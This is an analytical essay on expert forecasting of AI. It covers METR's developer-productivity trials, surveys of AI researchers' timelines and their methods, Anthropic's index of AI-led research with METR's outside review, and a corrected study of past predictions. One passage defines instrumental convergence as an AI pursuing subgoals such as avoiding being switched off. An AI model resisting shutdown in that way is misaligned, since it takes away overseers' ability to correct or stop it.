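Researchers can rarely compare experts' beliefs about AI with a measurement. METR did so in its early-2025 experiment, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use.

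The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. This kept them from saving the easy tasks for AI, which would have made the tools look better than they were. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

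METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. It told them how the trial would work and paid them more for more accurate predictions.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
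| Measured | 19% more |

The machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies, and they did no better than the economists. The developers came closer, but they too got the direction of the effect wrong, and weeks of using the tools hardly changed their minds. They misjudged the tools' effect even though they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the time developers expected a task to take and the time it took, whether or not they could use AI.

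The trial is weak evidence of what AI can do elsewhere. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. Becker and colleagues warn that newcomers to a project, or people starting a small one, might well work faster with the same tools. Because the trial had only 16 developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

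The trial is better evidence about expert judgement, but it still has limits. The average for machine-learning experts combines company staff with academics, so it can't show whether the company staff did better. The experts were also predicting the result of a single, unusual experiment. Still, they only had to judge the effect of existing tools, which should be much easier than predicting future ones.

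In August 2025 METR began a second trial, of newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones in 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR (2026) says it believes the tools now speed developers up more than they did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

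The trial ran into problems because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

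Given the follow-up, the 19% slowdown is not an established fact about current tools. The follow-up does less to restore confidence in people's estimates of their own speed, which METR still considers quite unreliable. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but they also valued it in the first trial, when it slowed them down.

### Do AI researchers know the safety debate?

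Good's original claim held only if people could keep the ultraintelligent machine under control. Some researchers have spent years studying how to do that, but many people who build AI have never studied it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in AI how well they knew four concepts from this research. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

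One of the concepts was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI would pursue certain subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, whatever its main goal was. Another was *scalable oversight*, ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. The most familiar concept was the alignment problem, how to get AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, but a third of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. By comparison, everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms. The abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

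Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

That is possible, but the worry could easily come first, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, which had no clear effect on their opinions. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, one might expect the passages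 to have changed some sceptics' minds, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

The sample is another reason for caution. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and people who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most were academics, and fewer than twenty worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the staff of leading AI companies. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

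Only 27% of all respondents in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers were much more inclined to agree than the academics and engineers, although they knew slightly less about machine learning. Perhaps they had thought harder about where the methods lead, or perhaps people who expect AGI soon are drawn to safety work. The survey tested only whether respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety, which is different from knowing how fast AI will improve.

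### How much AI research does AI do?

The private knowledge most relevant to the intelligence explosion is how much AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic published a prototype index of this in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

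By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate AI's contribution or accept an employee's overly positive message as accurate.

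Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. If it means 26% of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people have to use the time they save to check Claude's work. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

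Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research are more modest than the rapid rise in the index might suggest. The company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that in September the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing and safety document released with the model.

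Employees give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

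In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still direct it and set the priorities. The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and saw no upward trend.

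Naam and OpenAI could both be right. OpenAI's claim concerns a level of ability, which a system can reach and then stay at, while Naam was looking for a rising trend. The trend matters more for an intelligence explosion. But the published chart alone doesn't show whether the models had stopped improving, whether the tasks were a poor test of the improvement, or whether people were still doing the parts that mattered most.

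### What outside evaluators can add

Most of these figures come from records that only the company can see. An outsider who doubts the 26% can't reread the Slack messages and rate them again. Even with the records, an outsider would have no second Anthropic that worked without AI to compare against. Sarma and colleagues conclude that AI companies are best placed to track the automation of their own research, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signs would be far less reliable. Independent forecasters can have that knowledge only if companies give outsiders access.

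Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to the test scores of unreleased models and to data on training and computing. The researchers also interviewed about 15 members of staff. In their report, published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Infobae, they estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but this figure is also very uncertain.

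The report conflicts less with Anthropic's estimates than the headlines suggested. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. Progress can therefore be nearly twice as fast as before without AI having doubled it. METR also warned that its main measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

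METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written about an earlier Anthropic risk report, objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could automate research completely. According to METR's later figures, that acceleration was already happening.

Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version and took out the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only state what access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and which findings depended on the missing material. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern,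 but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, where before it had to rely on Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has much less to gain from the answer, although METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

Whether AI progress is speeding up can have consequences for the company building it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing a report by her colleagues, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic said it would publish its own assessment in the following weeks. An outside opinion from someone who has seen the data is useful when a company is deciding whether it has crossed its own threshold.

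Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to systems and data comparable to what employees get. McCandlish says that METR's review was separate from this plan. Evaluators who stay in the company could track the same measures each month, do their own ratings of a sample of the work records, and notice if the company changed a definition when the figures became awkward. If several organisations had access, they could also disagree with one another in public. This would help little if the company could still remove whatever it liked from their reports. Evaluators at one company also can't tell whether its rivals are moving faster.

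Embedded evaluators could also test directly whether builders forecast better than other people. The material METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform on various measures. Evaluators could keep forecasts like these, ask outsiders to predict the same results from public information, and score both groups when the model is finished.

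## Who has been counted as an expert in surveys, and how much does the choice change the answer?

Outsiders rarely see AI companies' internal forecasts, so most of what they know about researchers' expectations comes from surveys. The subject has no credentials, so surveyors in effect define "expert" by choosing whom to invite. They have invited conference guests, much-cited authors, fellows of a learned society, everyone who published at certain venues, and people from several professions. They have also asked about different milestones.

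### Whom the surveyors invited

Bostrom took the dates in *Superintelligence* from a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups to ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an even chance of existing (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than the "every task" definition that later surveys used.

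| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Guests at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
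| All | 170 of about 549 | 2040 | 75% |

Many guests at the philosophy conference doubted large claims about AI, while those at the AGI conferences wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Yet all the groups' median dates for HLMI were within ten years of each other. They disagreed far more about what would follow HLMI, a question closer to Good's claim. The AGI group gave superintelligence a 90% chance within 30 years of HLMI, and the most-cited authors gave it 50%. The combined figure was 75%, largely because the AGI group supplied 42% of the replies.

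Müller and Bostrom left anyone who ticked "never" out of their averages. Only seven people ticked it when asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely, but 28, about a sixth of the sample, did so for 90%. The median of 2075 for the 90% question therefore excludes the people who doubted HLMI most.

In *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the figures in Bostrom's book. He complained that the book did not give the response rates or the wording of the questions, and that it relied on data collected in Greece. About 40% of the replies did come from the Greek association or from the philosophy conference, which met in Thessaloniki.

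Etzioni polled the Fellows of the AAAI, a title the association awards for distinguished work in AI. Of 193 Fellows, 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Combining the last two groups, Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

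Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that "more than 25 years" could mean 26 years or centuries, and that Russell had chosen that answer himself. They added that Bostrom's case for taking the risk seriously didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

The two polls are compatible. A Fellow who shared the typical view of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors would have expected HLMI in about 2050 and thought superintelligence as likely as not to follow within another 30 years, and so would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. Etzioni's poll also found that a quarter of the Fellows who responded rejected superintelligence outright, which a median date can't show.

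AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, uses a rule instead of choosing groups. It counts anyone who has recently published at certain leading AI research venues as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), added three conferences and a journal. It reached 18,459 authors, of whom 2,778 answered.

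The rule keeps the surveyors from picking people they agree with, but it sets a low bar. Half of those who answered in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. The answers of Bengio and Selman, two of the participants thanked by name in the paper, counted no more than those of a doctoral student with one published paper.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, so the answers predate most of the recent growth in AI agents. The details here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. The surveyors sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 answers, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They warn that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies,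 which increasingly publish less at the venues the survey drew from.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, also counts people outside AI research as experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) describe its panel, which answers monthly questions about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The 339 members are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute looked for prominent people in each profession, so its selection depended more on the organisers' judgement than AI Impacts' did.

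*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. Someone who answered 2050 and 80% would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would reach an even chance some years later.

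| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Replies | Milestone | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference guests, a Greek professional body, most-cited authors | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | None; 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
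| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | Same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | Same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel from four professions | Panel of 339 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

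The method of averaging also affects these dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040, but the mean was 2081. The form allowed answers from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers raise a mean. The four-decade gap between the two averages is far larger than the gap between any two of their groups.

People often call AI Impacts' dates medians too, but the surveyors calculate them differently. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The surveyors fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Few respondents may think the chance is 50% by that year. If half of them gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50%.

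### How far groups differ

The widest gap among the early polls is between enthusiasts and the rest of the profession. Müller and Bostrom recount that the organisers of a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could do Nobel-level research. The questions differed, and "every aspect" of intelligence may have put off people who doubt that machines can be conscious. Even so, either poll alone would have given a very misleading idea of what experts thought.

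Among researchers who publish in the same places, eminence makes little difference to forecasts. In their 2016 survey, Grace's team found that neither a respondent's citation count nor their seniority helped to predict the date they gave for HLMI. A survey of famous researchers might therefore produce much the same date as a survey of junior ones. This is mildly reassuring about AI Impacts' low bar, but it would be more reassuring if we knew that the senior researchers' dates were accurate.

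Where respondents studied mattered much more. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the gap had narrowed, but respondents educated in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The respondents publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. They may have absorbed different attitudes to technology at home, or understood the question differently.

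The academic surveys provide the least information about company staff. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

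Part of that second gap must come from the jobs themselves, since AI is better at programming than at nursing or plumbing. The question about Nobel-level discoveries doesn't have this problem, but the comparison still can't separate what Anthropic's staff know from the optimism that led them to work there. It also doesn't show how they differ from university researchers, whom Sacher and colleagues didn't include.

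A smaller poll suggests that some researchers outside the companies now also have very short timelines. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. But slightly more than half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

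These results come from a small press poll and differ sharply from AI Impacts' date of 2042. Cybernews set a lower bar for AGI, defining it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which leaves out physical work and cost. Its respondents had also seen nearly two more years of progress. Any of these factors could explain much of the gap.

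Individuals within one group can differ more than the groups do, so a group's median is a poor guide to what any one member believes. Sarma and colleagues cite a question that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts in 2025, on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. By comparison, the experts' and superforecasters' median dates for AGI are only three years apart.

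### Tasks, occupations and dates

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, which the surveyors call HLMI. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*, which the surveyors call full automation of labour. AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether this would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

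| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation, or come close. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first or earlier, and certainly not two generations later.

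Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or considered how long employers would take to adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

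Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent has to be inconsistent. But the surveyors assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions on average. Suppose a researcher asked half the residents of a town how many kilometres it was to the capital, and the other half how many miles. If the residents knew the distance, the two averages would agree after conversion. If one average were still three times the other, the likely explanation would be that most residents had guessed and that the units had influenced their guesses.

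In 2023, respondents forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 24 years away and full automation 93, almost four times as far. This gap suggests that most respondents had no settled estimate to report and worked out an answer from whatever the question brought to mind. The inference isn't certain, since a person could hold firm and quite different views about software tasks and about whole jobs that involve manual work.

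Another experiment in the survey avoids that objection because it asked everyone about the same milestone. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. People who named years put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Some of the difference may come from curve-fitting, because the surveyors had to extrapolate the 50% date for anyone who gave HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years. But the same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues themselves treat it as evidence that the forecasts aren't accurate.

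Grace and colleagues used a third method, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. The agreement with HLMI mildly supports the earlier date, though progress in separate areas need not add up to a machine that can do everything.

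Surveys that repeat the same wording are better evidence of how opinion changes. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in little more than a year. The wider invitation list doesn't explain the fall, since respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as the whole sample. Even the respondents who gave probabilities, and so gave later dates, expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than the combined sample had in 2022.

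However, the 2016 and 2023 surveys shared 18 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, and the expected dates for 15 of them moved later. These shifts don't show how often such forecasts come true.

Many AI researchers seem unaware of how widely their colleagues' views vary. In a 2023 survey, 44% said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, and only 10% said "a lot". Their forecasts ranged from a few years away to never.

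### The intelligence explosion in the surveys

Most citations of these surveys concern the date of high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts has also asked directly about the intelligence explosion. One question presents an argument, much like Good's, that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2023, the median respondent gave an "even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct.

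Other questions produced more cautious answers. The median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Müller and Bostrom got similar answers a decade earlier, when their whole sample gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI. Someone who accepted both AI Impacts' 2047 date and its 20% figure would see only about a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and lead to explosive progress within two years.

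These answers have hardly changed since 2016, although the predicted date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period. Respondents may have reasoned correctly that better chatbots were weak evidence about how feedback between generations of AI would work. But "even chance" is also the natural choice for someone with no opinion, and only about 300 people answered each of these questions. The strength of the feedback is partly an economic question, so the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its 68 economists, would be a better group to ask.

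### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the authors AI Impacts reached didn't reply, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. If people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to answer, the published dates will be earlier than those the whole group would give. For example, suppose half of those who replied expect high-level machine intelligence by a certain year. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, only a third of the whole group would hold it.

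A critic in the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested raising the response rate by inviting a random sample of 4,000 people and offering each of them $100. AI Impacts had offered each participant $50, or about $139,000 in all if everyone took it. The critic's survey would cost less if fewer than about 1,390 people replied, and 1,390 replies would be a response rate of 35%, more than twice what AI Impacts achieved. A smaller survey with a higher response rate would be less precise but probably less biased.

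*Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (Grace, 2025) describes several precautions the surveyors took. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team tested the $50 payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate, and then offered it to everyone. Grace also notes that a 15% response rate is normal for so large a survey, and that in a later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers the response rate was only 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't show that the people who replied were typical.

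Grace's stronger evidence concerns who replied and whether they finished. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at the later questions about extinction. The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied and found that women had responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

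People with first degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the date earlier, which is the opposite of what critics suspect. With a gap of 11 years between regions, a rough calculation puts the correction at less than two years, whatever the share of researchers educated in Asia.

To check whether worried people had inflated the survey's estimates of risk, Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence against the charge that campaigners produced the figure. It doesn't show whether the survey's dates were biased, because people who are excited about the pace of AI but not worried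 about extinction might also be more likely to answer a survey on AI progress.

An entirely self-selected group can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question about extinction. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Self-selection is only part of the explanation, because the audience weren't AI researchers and they answered more than two years later. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that AI Impacts' sample consists mostly of people with a special interest in the danger.

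Both academics and company staff select themselves into a field when they choose a career, and a survey's invitation letter cannot correct for this. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### Where the respondents got their views

Fisher and Severini raise a more fundamental objection, that surveys lend scientific credibility to views the respondents had absorbed from writers on the singularity. If they are right, a survey partly measures how far those writers' ideas have spread, and a writer who cites it as support for those ideas is counting the same opinion twice.

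The charge fits Müller and Bostrom's survey best. Of their 170 replies, 115 came from attendees of conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted, and they acknowledge that these attendees knew who was asking. Bostrom then used the results in his book. The two did try to avoid leading people, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" because terms such as "singularity" would have linked the questionnaire to a particular school of thought.

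The objection applies less to AI Impacts' surveys. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and in Field's smaller survey most respondents barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. But people can pick up a predicted date from newspapers or colleagues without reading Bostrom or Kurzweil. AI Impacts also presents the argument for an intelligence explosion before asking respondents what they think of it.

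The forecast date for HLMI moved sharply earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which could support either side. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, so respondents had new evidence about what AI could do. They had also seen a year of excited press coverage and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers. To separate these influences, surveyors could ask respondents what had changed their minds, or compare researchers who had used the new systems heavily with those who had mostly read about them.

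Grace defends the surveys on narrower grounds than many people who cite them. She grants that the forecasts are probably unreliable, but argues that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction, and that the surveys disproved this whether or not the respondents' numbers were right. This second argument doesn't justify relying on a date such as 2047, which is useful to a policymaker only if it is roughly correct.

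## How have long-range predictions of AI turned out?

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed, although a date such as 2047 can't be checked yet. The best-known study of these predictions is by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but that finding came from a misread spreadsheet column.

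### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. The paper attributes 62 of the 95 to experts and 33 to non-experts. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 21 of the experts' predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-experts' (39%), and graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical.

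Four years later Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. She reconstructed the mistake as follows:

1. One set of columns recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The eight possible answers included a causal model, a philosophical argument and "expert authority".
2. "Expert authority" apparently covered experts who trusted their own intuition without giving further reasons, and also non-experts who relied on the judgement of experts.
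3. Armstrong and Sotala read this label as meaning that the person was an expert. Exactly 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, which matches the sizes of their two groups.

An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert. The "non-experts" included Goertzel and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, and the "experts" included Brad Darrach, a journalist who had written about AI for *Life* magazine. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups because each had made several predictions and justified them differently.

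Sotala (2016) confirmed that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding had led to the other reading. Armstrong agreed. Sotala added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. He stood by the broader conclusion that AI experts predict timelines badly, since experts contradict one another, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists would not expect good judgement on such a task.

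### What the corrected groups show

AI Impacts sorted the people in the database by their field of work, and Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group's predictions were. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a version of the data with duplicates and other doubtful entries removed.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
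|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, though the samples are tiny. The medians for futurists and for "others" each come from six people, and the 13% in the bottom group could be one person out of eight. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered whether AGI researchers knew more than their colleagues, were overoptimistic about their own projects, or had chosen the field because they already expected success. She found the data fitted all three about equally well.

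The dates still cluster after the correction. However one labels the predictors, 34 of the original 95 predictions (36%) lie 16 to 25 years ahead. Cynics say people choose such dates because they are close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to check during the predictor's career. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence for the clustering weak and finds little sign that a bias causes it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

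Their comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same errors as the fifteen that had already failed, because both groups placed AI about equally far ahead. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that equal numbers of people in 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, both sets of 10-year predictions have failed, along with one set of 20-year predictions, but none of the 30-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore tend to place AI fewer years ahead than the whole collection does, even if people's habits never change. If the two look alike, newer predictors are probably behaving differently from older ones.

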